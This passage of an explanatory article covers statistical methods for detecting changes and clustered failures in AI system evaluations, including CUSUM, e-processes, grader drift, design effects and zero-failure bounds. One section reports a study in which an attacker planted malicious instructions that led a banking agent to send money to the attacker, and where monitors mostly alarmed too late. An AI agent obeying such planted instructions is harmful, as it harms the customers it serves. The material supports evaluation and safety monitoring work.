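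Ross and colleagues designed a method for monitoring results as they arrive. After each new trial, it divides the log in two at every possible place and applies Fisher's exact test to each division, as if the evaluator were comparing two finished batches. It then takes the division with the strongest evidence of a difference. Because the method runs so many tests, the ordinary 5% limit would be far too lenient. To set suitable limits, they simulated a million streams of 2,000 trials and chose values that gave streams with a constant pass rate the same small chance of a false alarm at every trial.

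Those simulations used a failure rate of 50%, where false alarms are most frequent, so the method gives fewer false alarms than intended at other rates. When the target was an average of 500 trials before a false alarm, the simulated average was 500 at a failure rate of 50%, a little over 600 at 5% and about 1,000 at 1%. In the simulations, the method detected changes about as well as a CUSUM that was given the failure rates before and after the change. It also estimates when the failure rate changed, using the point where the most striking division falls.

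A monitor calibrated on one system can perform badly on another. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) used a CUSUM to monitor the steps of AI agents for signs of trouble. Dubey set its threshold using healthy sessions with one model, then applied the monitor to a different model doing matched tasks. It raised false alarms on 75% of healthy sessions and was hardly better than chance at distinguishing healthy sessions from failing ones. After Dubey recalibrated it on the second model, it distinguished them well. An evaluator who replaces the model she is testing should therefore expect to collect a new baseline.

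A few hard tasks in a row can also look like a change in the system. Hospitals face the same problem because some patients are sicker than others. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes a CUSUM for detecting a rise in a hospital's failure rate, and a version that accounts for each patient's estimated risk. In that version, the death of a very sick patient after surgery adds less to the score than the death of a healthy one.

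An evaluator can adjust the score for each task's usual failure rate. A rise in the failure rate from 5% to 20% multiplies the odds of failure by 4.75. The same increase in odds would raise a 50% failure rate to 83%. A failure on a task that the system used to fail half the time should therefore add only 0.50 to the score, while a pass should subtract 1.06. On an easy task with a 5% failure rate, a failure still adds 1.386 and a pass subtracts 0.172.

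### Tests that remain valid whenever the evaluator stops

A CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm, however high the threshold. An evaluator who wants to limit the chance of ever raising one can use an e-process, as *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) does to monitor AI agents. An e-process is a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis, here that the failure rate is still 5%. It is never negative, and if the hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most 1 no matter when the evaluator stops.

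The running product from Wald's test is an e-process. It starts at 1, and while the failure rate is 5%, the average factor per trial is

0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 = 1.

We can think of the product as a gambler's money in a fair game. She starts with one pound and bets that the failure rate is 20%. If the rate is really 5%, her bets gain nothing on average, so she is unlikely ever to become rich. In 1939, the mathematician Jean Ville published an inequality showing that the chance of the product ever reaching 1/α is at most α. An evaluator who stops when the product reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however long she watches and however often she looks.

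Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that sequential methods suit deployed language models because people query them repeatedly and use the results to decide what to do next. Repeating a test until the answer is clear would invalidate an ordinary p-value but not an e-process.

The plain product is slow to detect a late change because it compares a failure rate of 5% with one of 20% from the first trial onwards. After 50 passes at the start, it has shrunk to 0.842⁵⁰, or about 0.0002. It then takes nine failures in a row to bring it to 20, although three would have been enough at the beginning. The 50 passes are strong evidence against a 20% failure rate from the start, but they don't show whether the system broke at trial 51.

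One way around this is to reset the product to 1 whenever it falls below 1, as the CUSUM does. Three failures are then always enough to bring it to 20, but Ville's inequality no longer applies, because each reset gives the gambler another pound to bet.

The other is to divide the first pound among many possible change points. For a stream of up to 1,000 trials, the evaluator can put a thousandth of a pound on a bet that begins at trial 1, another thousandth on a bet that begins at trial 2, and so on. The total is still an e-process, since each bet is fair and together they cost one pound. After 50 passes, it now takes six failures in a row, rather than nine, for the total to reach 20. Most of that total comes from the bets that began at trial 51 or shortly before. Six is still twice as many as three, but the extra failures are needed to keep the chance of a false alarm below 5% across all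 1,000 trials.

A bet on a rate of 20% does poorly if the rate has risen only to 10%, so she can also spread her money over several possible new rates.

Ville's inequality requires the right probabilities, which nobody knows in most applications to AI agents. Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the likelihood ratio from past examples, so they set the alarm threshold using further examples instead of relying on 1/α. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested both thresholds on a small model's solutions to math problems. The 1/α threshold raised more false alarms than allowed when the limit was 5% or 10%, while the threshold set from examples stayed within its limits.

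### Calculating the probability of a change

To calculate the probability that the system has changed, the evaluator has to state how often she expects changes, as she did for the forty-trial log at the beginning. A CUSUM score of 4 or a product of 20 does not give her this probability. Bayesian change-point detection recalculates it after every trial.

In the simplest version, the failure rate starts at 5%, and before each trial there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it jumps permanently to 20%. The evaluator tracks the probability that the jump has already happened. Before each trial, she raises this probability slightly to allow for a jump at that moment. After the trial, she multiplies the odds of a jump by 4 for a failure or by 0.842 for a pass. The table shows the resulting probability when failures follow a long row of passes, for jump chances of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

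| Failures in a row | Probability of a change, if jumps have a 1 in 1,000 chance per trial | Probability of a change, if jumps have a 1 in 100 chance per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 21% |
| 2 | 10% | 53% |
| 3 | 30% | 82% |
| 4 | 63% | 95% |

A long row of passes does not slow this method. In the first case, the probability of a change never falls below about 0.5%, because a jump could always have happened in the last few trials. Three failures raise it to 30%, and the CUSUM with a threshold of 4 sounds its alarm at this point. The system has probably not changed when that alarm sounds, but it probably has if changes are ten times as common.

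Fuller versions keep a separate probability for every possible change point and treat the old and new failure rates as unknown. The evaluator can then say roughly when the system probably changed, which helps her match the change to a software release. She can also allow for short outages, as in the earlier calculation. This flexibility is the main attraction of the Bayesian approach. Its weakness is that an evaluator with little experience of a system may have no good reason to choose between the second and third columns of the table.

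### Has the system changed, or the grader?

All these methods require failures to be judged by the same standard throughout the log. When the grader is a language model, its developer can update it without notice, and a stricter grader will make a system appear to get worse even if its performance hasn't changed. A team that can't tell which one changed might undo a harmless update to the system, or dismiss a real decline as a change in the grader.

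Li's solution uses 200 reference answers that people have already scored. After every five new items, the current grader scores one of the reference answers again. These answers never change, so a decline in the system can't affect their scores. If the gap between the grader's scores and the human ones shifts, the grader must have changed. Li monitors the system's scores with one e-process and this gap with another. If both raise an alarm, Li concludes that the grader has changed, unless the alarm for the gap comes much later.

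Li tested this on streams of 1,200 items from two datasets, one of chatbot answers and one of summaries, with a change after item 300. In one test the grader switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most of the average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method detected the switch in all 60 streams of chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 streams of summaries, after a typical delay of about 500 to 550 items. It needed many reference scores. With only 50 reference items and one new score for every 20 items, it detected the switch in 4 of 60 streams from each dataset.

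That test could not show whether the method avoids blaming the system, since Li's system monitor reacts only when scores fall. A harder test gave the original grader stricter instructions, which lowered almost all the scores. The scores then justified two alarms, and the method had to choose between them. When it waited up to 50 extra items for the reference items to catch up, it wrongly blamed the system in 29 of 120 streams of chatbot answers. With up to 300 extra items, this fell to 10. For summaries, where the stricter instructions lowered scores more, the errors fell from 5 to none.

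Li also tested a close relative of the CUSUM on the same reference scores, with a threshold set on unchanged streams. Its false alarm rates were 8% and 3% for the two datasets, but it detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in only 8% and 40% of streams. The e-process had 3% false alarms and detected the switch in 97% and 83%. The e-process did well, but this is one comparison by the person who designed the method, and a different CUSUM setup might have done better.

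Reference items can also be used without e-processes. An evaluator who suspects her grader has changed can give it a few hundred old transcripts and compare the new scores with the old ones. The transcripts should cover every kind of task in the test. Li points out that a grader might change only on, say, questions about code, and a mixed set with few of these could miss the change.

### When the record ends before the alarm

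A detection delay of 26 trials matters little in a test of several thousand, but it is a serious problem if the system can do harm within the first ten. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, examined this problem using records of an AI agent doing simulated banking tasks while an attacker planted malicious instructions in the material it read. Singh counted a security violation, such as sending money to the attacker, as a failure, and replayed the records through two monitors that would have shut the agent down at the first alarm.

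Both monitors multiplied likelihood ratios and stopped when the product reached 20. They took 5% as the normal rate of violations. One compared it with a rate of 50%, and the other averaged over many higher rates.

| Monitor | Attacked streams of four tasks with no alarm | Attacked streams of eight tasks with no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Compares 5% with 50% | 17 of 48 (35%) | 33 of 50 (66%) |
| Averages over higher rates | 23 of 48 (48%) | 36 of 50 (72%) |

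The eight-task streams come from a separate experiment, in which the attacker had to guess when to act and often held back. Singh replayed two other groups of eight-task streams, and many of those also ended without an alarm.

For the first monitor, a violation multiplies the product by 10 and a safe task multiplies it by 0.53. One violation in four tasks never brings the product to the alarm threshold of 20, but two always do, so the 17 four-task streams without an alarm had at most one violation each. A single violation could have happened at the normal rate, so these streams contained no clear evidence of a raised violation rate.

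The alarms that did come prevented little harm. Without a monitor, the attacked agents committed an average of 2.00 violations in four tasks. With either monitor, the average fell only to 1.56, because at least two violations had usually happened before the alarm. Neither monitor raised a false alarm on 48 streams without an attack, but those streams contained no recorded violations that could have triggered one.

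An evaluator can sometimes get an earlier warning by monitoring the steps within each trial, since an agent may take dozens of them before it passes or fails. *CURA* (2026) applies a CUSUM to the steps of agents that operate a computer, using signals such as how much effort they spend. This method caught 42% of failing trials, typically 31 steps before the end, and raised false alarms on about 7% of successful ones. Schirmer and colleagues found that a simple rule, which raises an alarm as soon as one step's safety score falls below a fixed level, was competitive with the e-process monitors of Sadhuka and colleagues. On mathematical problems, the e-process monitors caught more wrong answers, but the simple rule detected errors earlier, about halfway through the solution.

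For short deployments, Singh concludes that statistical monitoring alone is not enough, and recommends limiting the agent's access and checking its actions as it works. If a single violation could empty a customer's account, the bank needs to block the transfer, because an alarm after the second violation would come too late.

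## Why do an AI system's failures come in clusters?

A cluster of failures can trigger an alarm even when the system hasn't changed, so an evaluator needs to find out why the failures clustered before blaming the system. Hard tasks may have come one after another, one mistake may have led an agent to make others, a shared server may have been malfunctioning, or several trials may have been near-duplicates. A change in the grader can also cluster failures in time, as in Li's experiments.

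### Hard tasks in a row

Suppose a system fails 2% of its trials on each of nine tasks and 82% on another, for an overall failure rate of 10%. An evaluator who runs each task ten times before moving on will see a few scattered failures, then about eight failures in ten trials, then a few scattered failures again. Without the task names, the log would look as if the system had broken and then recovered.

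Tasks often differ this much. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) analysed 22 language models that had each tried 108 tasks three times. The tasks involved applications such as calendars, email and online shops, and about 23.6% of the trials passed. The table compares the results for each pair of model and task with those expected if every trial were independent and had that same chance of passing.

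| Result of the three trials | Observed share of pairs | Expected share at a single pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All failed | 65.0% | 44.5% |
| Mixed | 22.5% | 54.2% |
| All passed | 12.5% | 1.3% |

The models, as well as the tasks, contribute to this pattern, since even the best model passed only 38.6% of its trials. But failures also cluster within a single model's results. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 recent models on 97 problems in industrial statistics, three times each. Each model passed between 23% and 37% of the tasks at least once, and between 10% and 29% all three times. If every task were equally hard, a model that passed 37% of them at least once would pass only about 0.3% all three times.

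### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

An agent reads its earlier steps before choosing the next one, so an early mistake becomes part of the input to later steps. Lee looked for this effect in agents' tool calls by listing, for each task, the tools that models from other families had used in more than half of their successful trials. After an agent called a tool outside this list, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too, which more than doubled the usual rate.

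Lee also compared passing and failing trials by the same model on the same task. In the first half of the trials, the model used the listed tools about equally in both groups. A statistically significant gap appeared only three-quarters of the way through, which fits a gradual drift better than a single early choice that caused the failure.

It's less clear that each unusual call causes the next. An agent that has settled on an unusual plan will make several unusual calls in a row, and the plan may be good. Lee estimates that restarting the third of trials that had strayed furthest would raise their pass rate by 8.8 points, but any sign that predicts failure would help in choosing which trials to restart, whether or not it causes the failure.

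These clusters occur within a single trial. If the evaluator starts every trial with a clean context and scores only the final result, she records ten bad steps in a row as one failure. She sees a streak if she scores each step separately, gives the agent several tasks in one conversation, or lets it keep notes from one task to the next. The failures then start with a mistake and continue until the conversation restarts, even if the later tasks are easy.

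Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, found that an agent's trials of the same task often diverge much earlier than Lee's result might suggest. Six older models did 19 office tasks ten times each, with simulated tools that always gave the same output for the same input. When two trials of a task differed in their tool calls, the first difference came within the first two steps 60% of the time. This is compatible with Lee's finding that passes and failures separate late, because many early differences may be harmless.

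On tasks where a model used nearly the same sequence of tools every time, 90.2% of its trials were correct, compared with 61.2% on tasks where the sequence varied more. Vague instructions could explain part of this gap, because the sequences varied most on the tasks that Yagubyan deliberately left ambiguous. Evaluators can still use variation in tool sequences to find the tasks where failures are likely to cluster, before anyone has graded them.

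### Shared machines and resource limits

Some failures have little to do with the model. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of programming tasks that specifies how much memory and processing power each task should get. Under the strictest setting, the server stopped a trial as soon as it exceeded its allowance, and 5.8% of trials ended in infrastructure errors. With the same model and tasks but no limit, 0.5% did, and the pass rate was 6 percentage points higher.

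Preventing crashes accounted for only part of those 6 points. When Anthropic tripled the allowance, infrastructure errors fell to 2.1%, but the pass rate barely changed because most of the trials that had crashed would have failed anyway. When it then removed the limit, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, while the pass rate rose by almost 4 because agents could now use methods that needed a lot of memory. On one task, some models began by installing a large collection of data-science software, which used up the strict allowance before they had written any code.

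A fixed limit makes the same tasks fail at any time of day, so they look like hard tasks. To tell the difference, the evaluator has to look at the error messages or raise the limit. An overloaded server instead makes unrelated tasks fail during the same period. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because its models responded more slowly when traffic was heavy, but it did not measure the effect.

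Agents can recover from some of these faults. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2025) interrupted agents' tool calls with timeouts, refusals due to heavy use and incomplete data. A simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults, and a more elaborate one that reflected on its failures recovered from 35 of 52. The test had only 20 tasks, and chance could easily explain the difference. The faults also affected each call at random. An agent can get past an isolated fault by trying again, but if a server is down for ten minutes, the second attempt will probably fail too.

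### Trials that are nearly copies

Language models usually vary their answers by drawing random numbers. If an evaluator starts the random-number generator from the same number, called a seed, for every trial of a task, she may get nearly the same answer each time. A server may also cache an answer, storing it and returning it when the same request arrives again. Three failures in a row may then be one failure recorded three times. If the failure rate is 10%, the probability of three such failures is 10%, rather than the 0.1% it would be if the trials were independent.

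When Kübler and colleagues repeated their test of a small Llama model with its randomness turned off, only 1.3% of the scores changed, so ten repetitions would have taught them little more about the model than one.

Evaluators can detect copied answers by their wording. In Yagubyan's experiment, which sampled the models' words with the usual amount of randomness, fewer than 5% of final answers to the same task matched exactly. An evaluator who finds the same long answer word for word in many trials should therefore suspect a cache or a repeated seed. Short answers such as "42" match too often to be useful for this.

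### How much information a clustered log contains

The within-group correlation, written ρ, measures how strongly trials in the same group tend to share an outcome. A group can be a task, a session or a server. If belonging to the same group makes no difference, ρ is 0, and if all trials in a group have the same outcome, it is 1. An evaluator can estimate it by counting how often two trials from the same group disagree:

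ρ = 1 − (share of same-group pairs that disagree) / 2p(1 − p),

where p is the overall failure rate and 2p(1 − p) is the share of independent pairs that would disagree. In Lee's data, 22.5% of the groups of three were mixed, and two of the three possible pairs in a mixed group disagree, so 15.0% of all pairs disagreed. Independent trials would have disagreed 36.1% of the time, which makes ρ about 0.58. This includes differences between models, so it would be somewhat lower for most of the models taken alone.

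With groups of m trials, clustering multiplies the variance of the observed failure rate by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would give as much information. Suppose an evaluator runs 300 trials, ten on each of 30 tasks, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so her 300 trials give about as much information as 55 independent ones.

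| Tasks | Trials per task | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 |
| 100 | 3 | 150 |
| 30 | 10 | 55 |
| 10 | 30 | 19 |
| 3 | 100 | 6 |

More trials on the same 30 tasks would hardly help the evaluator, so she would do better to add tasks. Even 3,000 trials on those 30 tasks would provide only as much information as 59 independent trials, and that equivalent could never exceed 60, however many she ran.

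An evaluator who ignores the design effect will raise many false alarms. Suppose she tests the old version of a system on 30 tasks and the new version on 30 others, running each task ten times. If the design effect is 5.5, her standard error will be too small by a factor of √5.5, or about 2.3, and a test meant to have a 5% false alarm rate will have a rate of about 40%. She can avoid most of this problem by giving both versions the same tasks and comparing the results task by task, as in McNemar's test.

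Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the same result from a model with two levels. Each task has its own pass probability, which the agent's abilities and the task's difficulty determine together, and trials of that task are independent given this probability. With T tasks and m trials of each, the variance of the average pass rate is

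v/T + q/(mT),

where v is the variance of the pass probabilities between tasks and q is the average variance of a single trial within a task. Extra trials shrink only the second term. The within-task correlation is v/(v + q), and substituting it into the design effect gives the same variance.

Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with pass probabilities drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and ran 20 trials of each. Treating all 400 trials as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, while the two-level calculation gave 7.3, nearly three times as much. Real agents can be this uneven. They also analysed a small Qwen model on roughly 100 tasks in each of five business settings, such as retail and banking. The standard errors they report imply a within-task correlation of about 0.35 to 0.7, depending on the setting.

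Tasks can form groups too. Peng and colleagues built their 97 tasks from 15 industrial cases, so tasks from the same case have a lot in common. At some points in a task, a check had failed and the right decision was to stop or change course. The 13 models faced 676 such decisions on their first attempts and got 19% of them right. If the decisions were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 16% to 22%. Peng and colleagues allowed for the grouping by case and got an interval from 8% to 30%, about as wide as 50 independent decisions would give.

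How much ρ matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If she cares only about her 30 tasks, the differences between them aren't a source of uncertainty, and more trials will measure the average failure rate on those tasks as precisely as she likes. If she wants to predict failures on other tasks of the same kind, she has only 30 examples, however many trials she runs on them. Cached answers are a problem in both cases, because repeating one gives her no new information, even about that task.

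The two-level model assumes that trials of a task are independent once the task's pass probability is fixed, so it doesn't cover clustering that arises when trials share a failing server or a cached answer. Milletarì and Kundu leave such dependent trials to future work.

### The chance of passing every time

A customer who relies on an agent every day may care less about its average pass rate than about whether it keeps passing. Researchers measure this with pass^k, the probability that k trials of the same task all pass. If the trials are independent, pass^k equals the task's pass rate raised to the power k.

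An evaluator can't calculate pass^k for a whole test by raising the average pass rate to the power k, unless all the tasks are equally hard. Suppose half the tasks always pass and half pass 80% of the time. The average pass rate is 90%, and 0.9⁸ is 0.43. But the easy tasks pass eight times out of eight with certainty, and the others do so with probability 0.8⁸, or 0.17, so the average pass^8 is

(1 + 0.17) / 2 = 0.58.

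Long streaks of passes or failures on one task are more common than the average pass rate suggests. If every task fails 10% of the time, the probability of three failures in a row on a given task is 0.1³, or 0.1%. If half the tasks fail 20% of the time and the rest never fail, the average failure rate is still 10%, but the average probability of three failures in a row is 0.4%, because it is 0.2³, or 0.8%, for half the tasks and zero for the rest.

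Gupta notes that pass^k equals the pass rate to the power k only if the repetitions are independent. Repetitions that copy an earlier answer violate this condition most severely. If a system passes 90% of tasks and every repetition returns a cached answer, its measured pass^8 will also be 90%, and it will seem far more consistent than it is.

Even when a task's trials are independent, raising the observed pass rate to the power k overestimates pass^k on average, because an overestimate of the pass rate raises the result by more than an equally large underestimate lowers it. With c passes in n trials, the unbiased estimate is the number of ways to choose k of the passes divided by the number of ways to choose k of the trials. If 8 of 10 trials pass, this formula estimates pass^5 as 56/252, or 22%, while 0.8⁵ gives 33%.

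Milletarì and Kundu compared the small Qwen model before and after extra training and found that the average pass rate and pass^k measure different things. The average pass rate rose in all five settings, including from 48% to 62% in banking. Their estimates of pass^5, the chance of passing all five tries, also rose, but the share of tasks that would pass at least once in five tries did not rise significantly. The training seems mainly to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already do. The observed pass rate still fell on 28 of the 104 banking tasks, so an update can raise the average while creating new clusters of failures.

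### Testing a log for clustering

Here is an invented log of 20 trials with 14 passes and 6 failures:

PPPPPFFFFPPPPPPFFPPP

The runs test counts the streaks, including any that contain only one trial. This log has five: five passes, four failures, six passes, two failures and three passes. If the failures fell in random order, the expected number would be

1 + 2 × 14 × 6 / 20 = 9.4.

Clustered failures produce fewer, longer streaks. There are 38,760 ways to arrange 14 passes and 6 failures, and 670 of them have five streaks or fewer, so a sequence with five streaks has a p-value of 1.7%. Such an order is unlikely to arise by chance alone.

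Now suppose the evaluator looks up the tasks and finds that the log covers four of them, with five trials each:

| Task | Results in order |
|---|---|
| A | PPPPP |
| B | FFFFP |
| C | PPPPP |
| D | FFPPP |

To check whether anything besides difficulty grouped the failures, she can shuffle the results within each task and keep the tasks in the same order. Tasks A and C look the same however their results are shuffled, task B has five possible orders and task D has ten, which makes 50 arrangements. Eight of them have five streaks or fewer, so the p-value is now 16%. The differences in difficulty between tasks are enough to explain the streaks, but they may not be the only cause. Even the most clustered of the 50 arrangements would have had a p-value of 4%, so this log had little chance of revealing another cause.

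Ritzwoller and Romano used the same method on basketball players, shuffling each player's shots separately so that differences in skill could not look like streakiness. They proved that only permutation tests keep the false-alarm rate exactly at the chosen level whatever the true pass rate is. Shuffling also corrects for the bias that Miller and Sanjurjo found.

The evaluator should choose what to measure before she looks at the log. Ritzwoller and Romano tried eight versions of their test on the Cornell shooting data. They varied the streak length and the comparison they made after it, and the p-values ranged from 0.004 to 0.30.

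She can also check whether failures cluster by session. Suppose a system fails 40 of 400 trials, spread over eight sessions of 50, and each session uses a fresh random selection of tasks. The numbers of failures are

3, 4, 5, 2, 12, 4, 3, 7.

If all trials were independent with a 10% failure rate, the number of failures in a session would follow a binomial distribution with a mean of 5 and a variance of 50 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 4.5, but the observed variance is 10.3. To test the difference, she adds up the squared distances from the mean to get 72, then divides by 4.5 to get 16. With eight sessions, chance would produce a value at least this large about 2.5% of the time. The fifth session contributes 49 of the 72, so she should look there first.

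The variance is 2.3 times that expected under a binomial distribution, which corresponds to a within-session correlation of 0.026. With 50 trials in each session, even this small correlation reduces the effective sample size from 400 to about 175.

The binomial distribution is the wrong standard if every session uses the same tasks. Suppose the system tries the same 30 tasks once per session, with a 2% chance of failing each of 27 tasks and an 82% chance of failing each of the other three. It will fail about three tasks per session, but the standard deviation will be 1.0 instead of the 1.6 the binomial predicts, because the same few tasks cause most of the failures every time. A session with six failures is then three standard deviations above average, but would be less than two under the binomial. The evaluator can avoid this mistake by shuffling each task's results between sessions and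 measuring how much the session totals vary.

### What short logs can't show

A test for streaks can miss a lot of clustering. Ritzwoller and Romano give a formula for the test's power when each result depends only on the one before and half of all trials pass. For a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, the formula gives these approximate values.

| Chance of a pass after a pass, and after a failure | 20 trials | 100 trials | 1,000 trials |
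|---|---|---|---|
| 55% and 45% | 12% | 26% | 94% |
| 60% and 40% | 23% | 64% | more than 99.9% |

An evaluator with 20 trials would miss a 20-point difference more than three times in four. She would need about 155 trials for an 80% chance of detecting it, and about 620 for a 10-point difference. She can combine several shorter logs to reach these totals, as long as all of them are equally streaky. If only half are streaky, she needs four times as many trials.

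She also loses power if she compares only trials that follow long streaks. With 100 trials and the 20-point difference, a test that compares the trials right after a pass with those right after a failure has 64% power. If she compares only the trials right after three passes in a row with those right after three failures in a row, the power drops to 26%, because this leaves out most of the log.

Short logs are even less useful when failures are rare. If two of 20 trials fail, they will be next to each other 10% of the time by chance, so finding them together is only weak evidence of clustering. An evaluator who already knows that her trials share tasks or servers should therefore allow for the design effect, regardless of the result of a test on a short log.

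### Telling the causes apart

Suppose server A handles tasks 1 to 50 and server B handles tasks 51 to 100, and the system fails three times on A and twelve times on B. No statistical test of this log can show whether B is faulty or its tasks are harder, because no task ran on both servers.

She can find out by giving each server the other's tasks. If tasks 51 to 100 fail about twelve times on server A as well, those tasks are harder. If they fail only about three times there, while tasks 1 to 50 fail about twelve times on server B, server B is causing the failures. Similarly, if she always runs the hard tasks in the afternoon, she can't tell whether failures come from the tasks' difficulty or from afternoon traffic.

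Randomising the order breaks these links in advance. She can go through all the tasks ten times, in a new random order each time, instead of running ten trials of each task in a block. She can also assign each trial to a server at random. Every long stretch of the log will then contain a similar mix of hard tasks, easy tasks and servers. She should also spread the trials over several hours and days, as Anthropic recommends for public coding tests, because a random order can't average out the effect of a bad afternoon if all the trials ran that afternoon.

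Randomising the order of trials scatters the failures on hard tasks, but it doesn't make the trials more informative. If the correlation between results on the same task (ρ) is 0.5, ten trials on each of 30 tasks give about as much information as 55 independent trials, in any order.

For every trial, the evaluator should record the task, start time, server, session, seed, software version and any error message. She can then sort the failures by each of these in turn. In a randomised log, different causes produce different patterns of failures.

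| Cause | Where the failures gather | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks | On the same tasks, at any time and on any server | Repeat those tasks on another day |
| Mistakes carried over in context | After a mistake, until the conversation restarts | Start each trial with a clean context |
| A memory limit | On the same tasks, with error messages about memory | Raise the limit |
| Server trouble | On one server or in one period, across unrelated tasks | Repeat the same tasks on another server |
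| Copies | On repeated trials of one task, with identical answers | Change the seed and turn off the cache |
| A lasting change in the system | From one trial onwards, on every server | Test the old version alongside the new one |

Several causes can act at once. A server that is overloaded in the afternoon may mostly affect tasks that need a lot of memory, so those tasks fail then and pass in the morning. The evaluator would miss this if she looked only at the totals for each task or each hour, so she also needs to compare the same tasks at different times.

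The old version especially helps the evaluator tell a lasting change from server trouble. If she switches between the two versions at random, an outage will affect both, but a fault in the new version will affect only that one. She can do this only if the developer still lets her use the old version, so it's worth asking for access before the update.

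## How much does a long streak of passes show about safety?

The methods described so far require some failures in the data. When an evaluator tests for something dangerous, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, she hopes to see no failures, and she may get only a long streak of passes. The failure rate is then probably low, but she still has to estimate it.

### The rule of three

If trials are independent and the failure rate is p, all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the more surprising a clean record would be. The evaluator can look for the rate at which it would happen only 5% of the time:

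(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

The rule of three says that after n passes and no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 passes, for example, the limit is about 1%. A limit ten times lower requires ten times as many passes. For 99% confidence, the 3 is replaced by 4.6.

The 95% is not the probability that this particular system's rate is below 1%. To work that out, the evaluator also needs a prior.

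The streak must also be her whole record, or a stretch that she chose before seeing the results. A system with a 10% failure rate typically produces 44 passes in a row somewhere in 1,000 trials. If she applied the rule to those 44 passes alone, she would get a limit of about 7%, which is below the true rate.

### Will the next 300 trials pass too?

An evaluator who knows nothing about the failure rate might start from a uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Under this prior, every possible number of failures in n trials is equally likely too. There are n + 1 possible numbers, from zero to n, so the probability of no failures is 1/(n + 1). In 2n trials it is 1/(2n + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next n trials all pass, given that the first n did:

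(n + 1) / (2n + 1).

After 300 passes this is 301/601, or about one half.

A long streak of passes is good evidence about the next few trials but poor evidence about a deployment much longer than the test. Starting from a uniform prior, the expected failure rate after 300 straight passes is 1 in 302, and at that rate 300 more trials would produce about one failure on average. The next trial has a 99.7% chance of passing, but the chance that the next 3,000 all pass is only 9%.

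### Very low failure rates

The limited evidence from a long streak of passes is a serious problem for systems that have to be extremely reliable. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that critical systems in civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The requirement isn't excessive, because even if a system met it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

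Littlewood and Strigini got the same even odds using hours instead of trials. If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, someone with no prior beliefs about it should give it a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000. To give it even odds of lasting a billion hours, she would first have to see it run for a billion hours without failing, or about 114,000 years.

She could start with a more favourable belief, but then her conclusion would rest almost entirely on that belief. Suppose she wants to be 50% confident that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, she would already have to be 46% confident before testing, and a thousand hours without a failure would raise that to 50%.

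Littlewood and Strigini looked for other evidence that could justify such a belief, and found none strong enough. If a development method has produced ten sufficiently reliable programs out of ten, a uniform prior gives only an 11/12 chance that the eleventh will be sufficiently reliable. Even that figure depends on showing that the first ten met the requirement, which is the original problem. They suggest designing the software's surroundings so that nobody has to rely on it being ultra-reliable. They cite British nuclear plant guidelines that never let an operator assume safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands.

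The same arithmetic applies to heavily used AI systems. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output per query would produce about one harmful output a day if it answered a million queries daily. An evaluator would need about three million passes and no failures to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in a million.

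### A more cautious prior

The uniform prior gives little weight to failure rates that are low enough for a system to pass every run of a test but still too high for safe use. It seems pessimistic because it gives a 99% probability to failure rates above 1%, but it spreads that probability evenly over rates up to 100%, and a few hundred passes rule out most of them.

In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) have the assessor state only how probable she thinks it is that the failure rate lies in each of a few ranges, rather than choose a single prior. Many priors fit these statements, and the method finds the one that makes future passes least likely given the test results.

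In an example from Salako and Muhammad, an assessor requires a 99% chance that the next 46 trials all pass. If she starts with a uniform prior over the failure probability, she needs 4,602 passes and no failures. Salako and Muhammad then keep only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure probability: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. In the worst case that fits these probabilities, she needs 46,861 passes.

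Solving their equations for this case shows why the extra trials are needed. The worst prior puts all the probability for failure rates above 1 in 10,000 on a single rate of about 1 in 4,200. A system with that rate has a 1.1% chance of failing in the next 46 trials, slightly more than the requirement allows, but it would pass 4,602 trials in a row about a third of the time. The assessor has to continue testing until such a system would almost certainly have failed at least once.

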